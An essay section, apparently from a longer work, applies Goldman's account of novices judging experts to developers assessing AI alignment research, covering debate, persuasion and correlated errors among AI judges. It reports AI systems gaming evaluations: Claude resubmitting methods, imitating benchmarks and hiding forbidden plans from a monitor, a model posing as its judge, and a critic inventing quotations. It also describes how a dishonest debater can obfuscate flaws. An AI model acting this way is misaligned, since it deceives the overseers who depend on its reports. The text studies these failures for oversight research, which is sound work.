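The simulated scientists try to estimate a biased coin's chance of landing heads, choosing among six values from 0 to 1. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their beliefs, some more accurately than others. They also give varying amounts of weight to the average belief of the colleagues with the best records so far. A scientist's record is the average accuracy of their past predictions about the next toss, and all records are public. Huang compares this community with one in which the scientists rank each other by track record but form their beliefs only from their own tosses.

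Over 600 runs of 100 rounds, the scientists who listened to each other ended up, on average, with less accurate beliefs than those who didn't. Their community was also much worse at recognising which members had accurate beliefs. Huang attributes this to a few scientists doing well early on by luck and everyone else moving towards their opinions. After that, the scientists' beliefs are so similar that their predictions score almost the same, and further tosses do little to show who is better.

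When the scientists ignored each other until the 51st round, listening made them much more accurate, although it then became harder again to tell who was best. Having half of them choose their informants at random brought a smaller improvement. Huang admits that real scientists often cannot wait, and that they have little reason to choose to consult colleagues with poor records.

The result depends on how people learn whom to consult. Huang compares it with a model by Bruner and Holman in which scientists learn this slowly, from the colleagues they have consulted, and can also change how many they consult. In that model, the most reliable scientists end up making observations and the unreliable ones consult them. Neither model is about AI, but Huang's suggests that a company that wants to rank several AI systems should, as a precaution, score them on many questions before letting them see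 each other's answers.

### The record of AI researchers so far

Some problems in alignment research come with a score, and AI systems have started to build a record on them. In one experiment, nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that the copies reached a score of 0.97 after 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. A score of 1 would mean the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

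Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 try to mitigate ten kinds of bad behaviour, each in a small open model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
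| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain a needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
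| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal and neglects what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

For each failure, five copies of Claude read the literature and proposed training methods. They trained the small model for about half an hour at a time, checked its score, and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score was based on how much of the gap between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance a method closed, combined across three to five public benchmarks. A method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. The experimenters rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities,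 and they prohibited using benchmark data or copying answers from stronger models.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. Ten successes are too few for the 3/*n* shortcut, but the full equation gives an upper bound of 26% on the rate at which such methods fail to carry over. That bound assumes the ten failures are a random sample, but Chen and colleagues chose widely studied ones. They then used the unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it was no longer a clean test of the chosen methods. They tested those methods with Petri, an auditing tool that simulates situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The methods did better than the untrained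 model in almost all of these audits, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The experiment also compared the AI researchers with 28 people who averaged 2.5 years of work on AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30, covering seven of the failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the methods of six human researchers.

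The comparison favored Claude, which could see its scores and revise its methods while the human researchers could not. Claude's result was also the best of about 150 noisy attempts, so it exaggerates how good the method is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check on general abilities, so Claude had little to beat. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that AI systems can supply promising methods for people to refine, on a scale that people cannot match, rather than as a direct comparison.

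The AI researchers' integrity record was good but not clean. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, Claude resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the cheating produced a method that the paper reported as its best. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and it could count only the cheating it detected. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model's misbehaviour tends to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

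Chen and colleagues also tested a case close to the developers' own, in which they had Claude Sonnet 5 fix the same ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap with around 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The score came from Petri audits of those ten failures, and the experimenters did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also point out that some failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, which leaves an AI researcher with no score to improve. The developers could therefore reasonably give an AI system an eleventh failure to work on if they had a good benchmark for it, but they would have much less reason to believe its report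 that no other failures remained.

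## Judging experts by how they argue

Developers who have no score to judge an AI system's report by can still ask the system for its reasons and see how well it answers someone who disagrees. Goldman describes two ways a novice can learn from an expert's argument.

A novice has direct justification for an expert's conclusion when the novice has good grounds for believing the argument's premises and for thinking that they strongly support the conclusion. The novice then believes the conclusion because of the argument, regardless of who presented it. Novices can rarely justify a whole argument this way, because many of an expert's premises are esoteric and a rival expert will usually dispute how well they support the conclusion. The developers have direct justification only for the parts of the system's report that they can follow and check.

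Indirect justification rests on how the experts perform in argument. Suppose one expert rebuts everything her rival puts forward, while the rival never manages to rebut her. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but can see that only one side has them, and Goldman thinks this is some evidence in her favour. To reach a belief about the disputed question, the novice must first infer that the best explanation of her performance is that she knows more, or is better at using what she knows, and then infer that this expertise makes her more likely to have reached the right conclusion.

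A juror who can follow the geometry showing that a bullet did not come from a certain window has direct justification for believing it. A juror who can't follow the geometry, but notices that one ballistics witness has an answer to every challenge, has to infer that she is an expert, and from that that her conclusion is true. The first inference could be wrong if a lawyer rehearsed the answers with her, and the second could be wrong if she is a real expert who argues for whichever side is paying.

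### A manner that money can buy

Goldman also mentions quick, smooth replies as a sign of expertise, but a much weaker one, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Such a market existed in ancient Greece, where the sophists taught rhetoric, and exists today in legal systems where each side hires its own experts.

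Guerrero thinks the objection also applies to Goldman's main case. Since novices do not follow the content, he sees virtually no limit to what coaching can achieve. A good coach would train an expert to respond confidently to every objection, even those the expert could not really answer. In a strategic expertise context, somebody usually has an interest in exploiting appearances, which might otherwise be a fair guide.

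This seems too pessimistic about debates in which the rival expert is competent. If a witness confidently gives an irrelevant answer, the other expert can point that out, and a listener who understands the words may be able to tell whether the answer was irrelevant. Coaching works best when nobody is there to object or when the listener cannot understand the objection.

Training gives language models something like coaching, because the people who rate them often prefer flattering or persuasive answers to true ones, as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues note in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026).

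### How persuasive AI has become

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

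The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversations, compared with 4.7 points for members of the public. The AI systems moved it another 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by only one point, which may have been chance. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, an AI system raised donations by 21 pence out of a possible £1, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

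The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the experimenters limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they made 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and were only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

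Goldman treats having an answer to everything as a sign of expertise, and AI systems now show this sign often. Inferring expertise from performance may even be sound here, since a model can probably recall more about ten policies than a debater can learn in eight hours. But the expertise is not evidence that the position is true, because the experimenters told every persuader which position to defend. These conversations had no second expert to object, though, and policy questions seldom have a clearly correct answer. The AI's influence also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That fading would not help the developers, who may have to act soon after reading a long report from a single adviser.

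Many AI systems also show their reasoning. A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and users often see this text or a summary of it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the step-by-step form makes the system look like something that thinks, which makes deferring to it conceivable, and that people actually defer if they also believe machines are objective and know better. But the displayed steps may not be the process that produced the answer.

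Lack and colleagues cite several experiments, though they ran none themselves. In one, an explanation raised trust even when its content was random. In a medical study, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Explanations made laypeople diagnosing skin conditions more inclined to follow the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its mistakes. This fits Goldman's distinction, since a doctor can check an explanation against medical knowledge, while a layperson can only be impressed that one was given.

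In alignment research, a monitor can catch cheating by reading what a model writes as it works. Some writers conclude that developers should discourage models from giving users reasons for their answers, but that goes too far for this field. A written plan to cheat is a good reason to distrust a model's result, while careful reasoning is a much weaker reason to believe it, because a model can learn to write such reasoning whether or not the result is right.

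### Setting two systems against each other

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems defend different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which has won. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so both systems would learn to argue honestly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the proposal included an image experiment, in which the debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify the images.

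AI debate is designed to provide indirect justification, but the judge makes a different inference than Goldman's novice does. The novice concludes that the debater who performs better has more expertise. When the debaters are copies of one model, they have equal expertise, so one may perform better because its side is easier to defend. If the truth is easier to defend, the judge can infer from their performance which side is right.

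Suppose the developers ask whether their new training method removes deception, and assign one copy of a model to each side. Call them Ada and Ben. A round might go like this:

1. Ada says that the method works, because the trained model told no lies in 2,000 test conversations, none of those conversations appeared in its training data, and they cover the situations that matter.
2. Ben could attack any of these claims and chooses the second. He says that 600 of the test conversations were in the training data.
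3. Ada replies that those conversations are merely on similar topics.
4. Ben quotes one test conversation and names the training file and line where the same text appears.
5. The judge opens the file and looks.

Ada loses if the text is there, and Ben loses if it is not. The judge needs no knowledge of machine learning, because the debaters have narrowed a question that nobody in the room could answer to one that anyone could. A win for Ben would show only that this argument for the method fails, not that the method does. If Ben had instead attacked the claim that the tests cover the situations that matter, the judge could not have settled the dispute by checking a file. The judge would also never have heard about a flaw that both copies had overlooked.

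### Flaws that nobody can find

Ben wins this round because he can say where the flaw is. Sometimes a debater knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the mistake, which Barnes described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can create this problem deliberately by breaking an easy question into parts that are hard to check.

A computer can quickly establish that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors, which may take far longer. If the number is the product of two different primes, the smaller one lies below its square root. A dishonest debater could claim that such a number is prime, split everything between 1 and the square root into 1,000 ranges, and say of each range that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that exactly one of these claims is false but not which, and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it. A judge who believes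 any argument that survives attack will believe this one, but a judge who rejects every long argument with uncheckable steps will reject many sound ones. The mathematical argument that the developers can follow only in places could be sound, or it could hide a false step in the same way.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability and doesn't have to find a flaw. The prover then picks a claim and states whether the estimate is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way. In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%, which allows for one false claim among them. The prover can no longer win just because the false claim is hard to find,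 and would have to be better than the estimator at locating the factor.

As *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the result, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one, provided that the argument is stable. An argument is stable, roughly, if small changes in the probabilities of its steps do not change its conclusion. The argument from 1,000 ranges is not stable, because raising each probability from 99.9% to 100% changes the conclusion from "the number has a factor" to "the number is prime". An honest prover therefore could not use it even for a prime number, and would have to find a more stable argument. An honest estimator can defeat a false argument whether or not it is stable, so instability makes debate less useful but not less safe. The loss of usefulness could be large in alignment research, where an argument that a model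 is safe may fail if any one of its many steps does.

### What judges make of a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early debate experiments with human judges. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 by letting the debaters read a text that was hidden from the judge. Debate then worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models helped both people and weaker models under the same conditions, and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

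These judges lacked information that the debaters had, so the debates may have helped mainly by showing them passages from the text. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues gave AI judges the same information as the debaters, and debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly. The developers need help both finding relevant information and understanding it, since they have not read all of the system's logs and would not understand everything in them if they had.

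Later experiments tested whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it slightly lower, at 60.0%. Carro and colleagues asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technical developments and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then judged alone improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Consultancy again did not help. Debate did not reliably help AI judges either. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

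People therefore seem to judge better after a debate than after listening to one adviser, but over 40% of those human judges still chose the false statement. Liu and colleagues tested how far presentation could mislead judges. They generated debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, fallacies, extra length or repeated early impressions. Among 369 judges, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. The figure may overstate the effect, because they kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge. Only 30% of the judges could tell which side was manipulative, and they chose that side less often.

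Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the training part of the 2018 proposal in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and before long almost all its solutions included text posing as the judge or a critic. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When they also trained the model to criticise its own solutions, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when they rewarded correct answers directly.

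The critic was not honest, however. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of its arguments, because otherwise it won almost every time by writing more. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them, though giving the solver a chance to reply helped. Telling the critic to admit when a solution was correct made no difference in the end, because it was rewarded more when the judge ruled against the solution. Debate can thus improve what a system learns even when many of the individual arguments are bad, but this doesn't help a developer decide whether to believe a particular argument.

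### When winning is evidence of truth

The strength of a debate win as evidence depends on how often a side wins when it is right compared with how often it wins when it is wrong. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the factor by which a win should multiply the odds that the side is right. If judges choose correctly 57.6% of the time whichever side is right, as in Carro and colleagues' debates, the factor is 57.6/42.4, or about 1.4. Someone who was 90% sure of a claim and then saw it lose such a debate should still be 87% sure.

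The factor was even lower in the detective debates. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. The side that spoke first won 63% of the time when it was right and 59% when it was wrong, a factor of less than 1.1. Speaking first helped a side far more than being right did. Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed in each, so some of the difference may come from the stories themselves.

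Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate helps. In their experiments, one AI system solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, another agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker system judged it. Adding a critic clearly improved the verdicts in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less than it did without a critic. Further argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because an input that makes a program fail gives the judge direct justification for rejecting the program, however credible the critic seems.

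Something similar may have helped Liu and colleagues' human judges. Those who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%, though careful judges may simply have been more likely to cite such evidence. Winning an argument is good evidence of being right when the winner points the judge to something the judge can check, and the loser had the ability and incentive to do the same. When the judge can only compare how the two sides sound, winning is mostly evidence of skill at arguing.

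The developers should give a lot of weight to a critic that finds test conversations in the training data, because they can open the file themselves. It is harder to know what to conclude when the critic finds nothing. The developers could plant flaws in sound reports and count how many the critic catches. If it catches 80% and raises no false alarms, its failure to find a flaw should lower a 50% chance of one to about 17%. But that holds only if the real flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones, and the developers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of.

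## When agreement between experts counts as evidence

If one critic finds nothing wrong with a report, the developers can ask another, and then several more. A novice can count the experts who agree without understanding what they say. Goldman doubts that the count alone is much evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If a thousand followers back the guru against one rival, a novice has in effect heard two opinions. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds nothing if all four took it uncritically from the same source.

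Followers who share all of a guru's views on a subject are right about it exactly as often as the guru is. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they would have agreed even if the guru had been wrong.

### What a second opinion adds

Goldman proves this with Bayes' rule, which works here as it does for a debate win. Suppose a novice is undecided about a claim H and learns that an expert, X, believes it. If X is right 80% of the time whether or not H is true, the novice should multiply the odds on H by 80/20, and even odds become 4 to 1. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice multiplies the odds again, by

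P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

The result depends on how Y came to agree:

| Second expert | Agrees when X is right | Agrees when X is wrong | Factor | Odds on H | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Copies X | 100% | 100% | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Nearly always follows X | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |

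Goldman calls Y a non-discriminating reflector of X if Y is equally likely to agree whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement then adds no evidence beyond X's opinion, even if Y follows X only 40% of the time. The first expert in the table is fully conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether H is true, knowing X's opinion doesn't help us predict Y's. Y's agreement can count as evidence without full independence, as long as Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

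A second expert's agreement can add evidence if they reached the belief without the first expert's help, for instance by running a separate experiment. It can also add evidence if they listened to the first expert's reasons, looked for objections the first had never considered, and agreed only after answering them.

A minority can also outweigh a majority. If three experts accept a claim but two of them copied the third, and two independent experts reject it, the odds are 4 to 1 against the claim, assuming that everyone who formed their own view is right 80% of the time. Goldman says he would not advise a novice to side with creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

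Experts can also depend on each other without any copying. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives the example of telling the sex of a chicken. Dawn judges by how a chicken moves its head, while millions of other people judge by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says that a chicken is female and everyone else says it is male, an onlooker should think the two equally likely. According to Barnett, the millions count as one opinion because once we know what one user of the strut method thinks, we can predict what all the others will think.

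### Followers who choose their guru

Goldman tries to prove that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing to the opinion it depends on. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argues that this is not true in general, that the proof makes an illegitimate assumption, and that Goldman's examples of the guru and the rumours are unconvincing. He gives a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side.

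The principle could fail if followers choose carefully whom to follow. Barnett discusses an argument of this kind by Jennifer Lackey. Suppose a student in a logic exam copies a neighbour's answer, but only after considering whether the neighbour is good at logic. The copied answer is then some evidence that the neighbour is reliable.

For example, suppose a novice thinks a guru is equally likely to be an expert who is right 80% of the time or a fraud who is right half the time. If the novice starts with even odds on a claim, the guru's endorsement raises them to 65 to 35, or about 1.9 to 1. Now suppose a follower investigates gurus before joining them, and would join 90% of the experts but only 30% of the frauds. When the novice learns that the follower has joined this guru, the probability that the guru is an expert rises to 75%, and the odds on the claim rise to about 2.6 to 1, even though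 the follower has never considered the claim.

Coady is therefore right that a copied opinion can count as evidence. But this case does not refute Goldman's formula, because copying does not by itself make someone a non-discriminating reflector, and the follower is not one from the novice's point of view. She is more likely to share the guru's belief when it is true, since true beliefs come more often from experts and she is more likely to join an expert than a non-expert.

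The benefit of careful followers is also limited, because any number of them can only persuade the novice that the guru is a real expert. That would bring the odds to 4 to 1, and one independent expert of the same quality would then raise them to 16 to 1. Similarly, other companies' use of the same AI system for their research is some evidence that the system is generally reliable, but it doesn't help the developers find out whether the system made a mistake about this training method.

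Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose. Suppose each person has private evidence that is right 80% of the time, and the first two make the same choice because their evidence agrees. The third should follow them even if her own evidence points the other way, since it only lowers the odds that they are right from 16:1 to 4:1. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a hundred people may reasonably agree based on only two people's evidence.

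### How often AI systems make the same mistake

Many instances of one AI model are like the people who use the strut method. Their answers vary somewhat because models usually generate text partly at random, so running a model again can reveal a mistake that happened by chance. It is much less likely to reveal a mistake that the model's training makes it prone to.

Developers train their models on similar data, so models from different developers may be less independent than they seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models,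 even when they came from different companies.

Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are tempting to everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by measuring how often other models chose each question's wrong answers. Pairs of models still shared more errors than chance would explain.

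Shared errors make voting less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Researchers often summarise how much a panel's errors overlap by calculating its effective number of votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, this number is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*). The panel has *k* effective votes if *ρ* is 0, meaning that one judge's errors don't help predict another's, and only one if *ρ* is 1, meaning that all the judges err on the same questions.

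Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to about 2.6. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found similar results for models that judge which of two answers is better, as did *SynthAVE* (2026) for models that check product labels.

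| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven developers (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Product-label judges (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A verdict from one judge who is right 92% of the time moves even odds to 11.5 to 1. Agreement from a second, equally accurate judge should raise the odds to 132 to 1 if the two judges' errors are independent, but only to about 19 to 1 if their errors have a correlation of 0.56.

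Agreement between AI systems is still some evidence that they are right. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, and 63.1% when they disagreed. But if their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time, not 9.1%. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, and many of the items were ambiguous, so some of these errors are debatable. However, even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models had only 2.7 effective votes.

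People also share errors, but apparently fewer than AI models do. Kohli estimates that ten people answering the same questions would have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

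### AI reviewers of AI work

A reviewer that shares an author's misconceptions will approve the errors that result from them. Kim and colleagues showed this by having some models judge other models' answers against their own. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever it matched their own. The effect was often larger for models from the same company.

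Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that nine AI judges all gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, but the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which is a bad sign for developers who plan to use the best models to check each other.

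It is less clear whether AI judges favour work because it is their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions, and judges placed answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found modest leniency of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such preference in any of the three model families it tested. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), three of ten judges scored their own work significantly higher and two scored it significantly lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the experimenters controlled for other differences.

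The results conflict partly because a judge may rate its own answers highly because they are good, or approve its own wrong answers because the questions are hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing how a judge treats its own wrong answer with how it treats an equally poor answer from a similar model. Even a reviewer with no favouritism will miss a flaw it would have introduced itself, so the developers need to worry about shared errors in any case.

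### Correct findings, overconfident conclusion

Experts who make no mistakes in their own work can still mislead a novice if their findings depend on the same assumption. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues apply this to an "overall safety assessment", their term for an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI system is not covertly pursuing its own aims. They imagine that an AI system writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor is safe in this sense. If the papers are independent, the risk looks low. But if they all assume the same theory of what drives AI behaviour, the risk is much higher than it looks, even if every paper is right about what its own evidence supports.

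Suppose the developers start with even odds that the successor is safe, and each paper doubles the odds. Ten independent papers would raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, leaving a risk of about 0.1% that it is unsafe. Now suppose all ten papers depend on the theory, which still has a 10% chance of being false, and are worthless if it is. Then there is a 10% chance that the risk is still 50%, so the overall risk is about 5%, some fifty times higher than if the papers were independent. An eleventh paper based on the same theory could not bring the risk below 5%.

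Such correlations arise partly because AI researchers share training and data. Bowkis and colleagues add that human reviewers share biases and that studies share methods and concepts. Some correlations are easy to notice, as when two papers use the same technique. Others may appear only when someone considers several papers together, because a group of findings can be dependent even if every pair is independent. Correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

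Bowkis and colleagues consider having an AI system pick out a few key papers, which would leave fewer correlations to work out. But the developers would then have to trust its judgement about which papers matter. Debate between AI systems doesn't solve the problem in its current form, because it breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument and has no good way to combine correlated probabilities. Bayesian belief networks, which engineers have proposed for other safety assessments, are more promising. These are diagrams that record which findings depend on which assumptions. The developers could use one to calculate the effect of a shared assumption, but only if someone had noticed the assumption and included it.

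### What would restore independence

Superficial variety, such as rewording the instructions or making the models' answers more random, barely changed the number of effective votes in Kohli's tests. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.9, as did keeping only the best model from each developer. The two models with the most similar errors were a Claude model and a Gemini model, which come from different companies.

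Larger differences between models help more. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, and the mixed panel's majority verdicts were right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a second set of questions, about safety, the leading models were less accurate and the mixed panel did best. A weak but independent reviewer is therefore more useful for raising doubts than for outvoting a strong one.

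Tieman and Markou offer a way to find models that are likely to fail differently. They measured how much two models' writing had in common by compressing their texts together, and adjusted the result to focus on the order of the characters. Among 38 models, the pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Differences in the texts' meaning did not have this effect. They did not test whether choosing reviewers this way would make a panel more accurate.

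The developers can also gather evidence using different methods and data. If one team tests the new model in conversations and another studies its internal computations, a flaw in the test conversations will not mislead both. For the same reason, a second set of tests is worth more if its designers have not seen the first. Both teams could still share an assumption about what deception looks like, so they should write down the assumptions behind each result.

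Human checks can add independence, depending on what people check. AI systems trained to win human approval are likely to make the kinds of mistake that human reviewers miss, so a person who only reads the system's report may be misled in the same way as the previous reader. Someone who designs and runs a new experiment has a better chance of finding a mistake. A critical reader can also add evidence by Goldman's second route, but only if they would have noticed a failure in the argument.

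The developers can measure how independent their reviewers are, but an outsider without access to the reviewers could not. They could give two reviewers the same reports with planted flaws and compare which flaws each misses. If each catches 80% of the flaws and their errors are independent, about 4% of the flaws will get past both. If they always miss the same flaws, 20% will get past both, and the second reviewer's approval adds nothing to the first's. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 test items, so a useful measurement might not need many more planted flaws than that.

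## The expert's interests and biases

Two reviewers who make different mistakes may still be biased in the same direction if both gain from the same answer. A novice can often find out what an expert stands to gain without understanding anything the expert says. Goldman thinks that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that her rival is, and no other reason to prefer either, the novice should trust the rival more.

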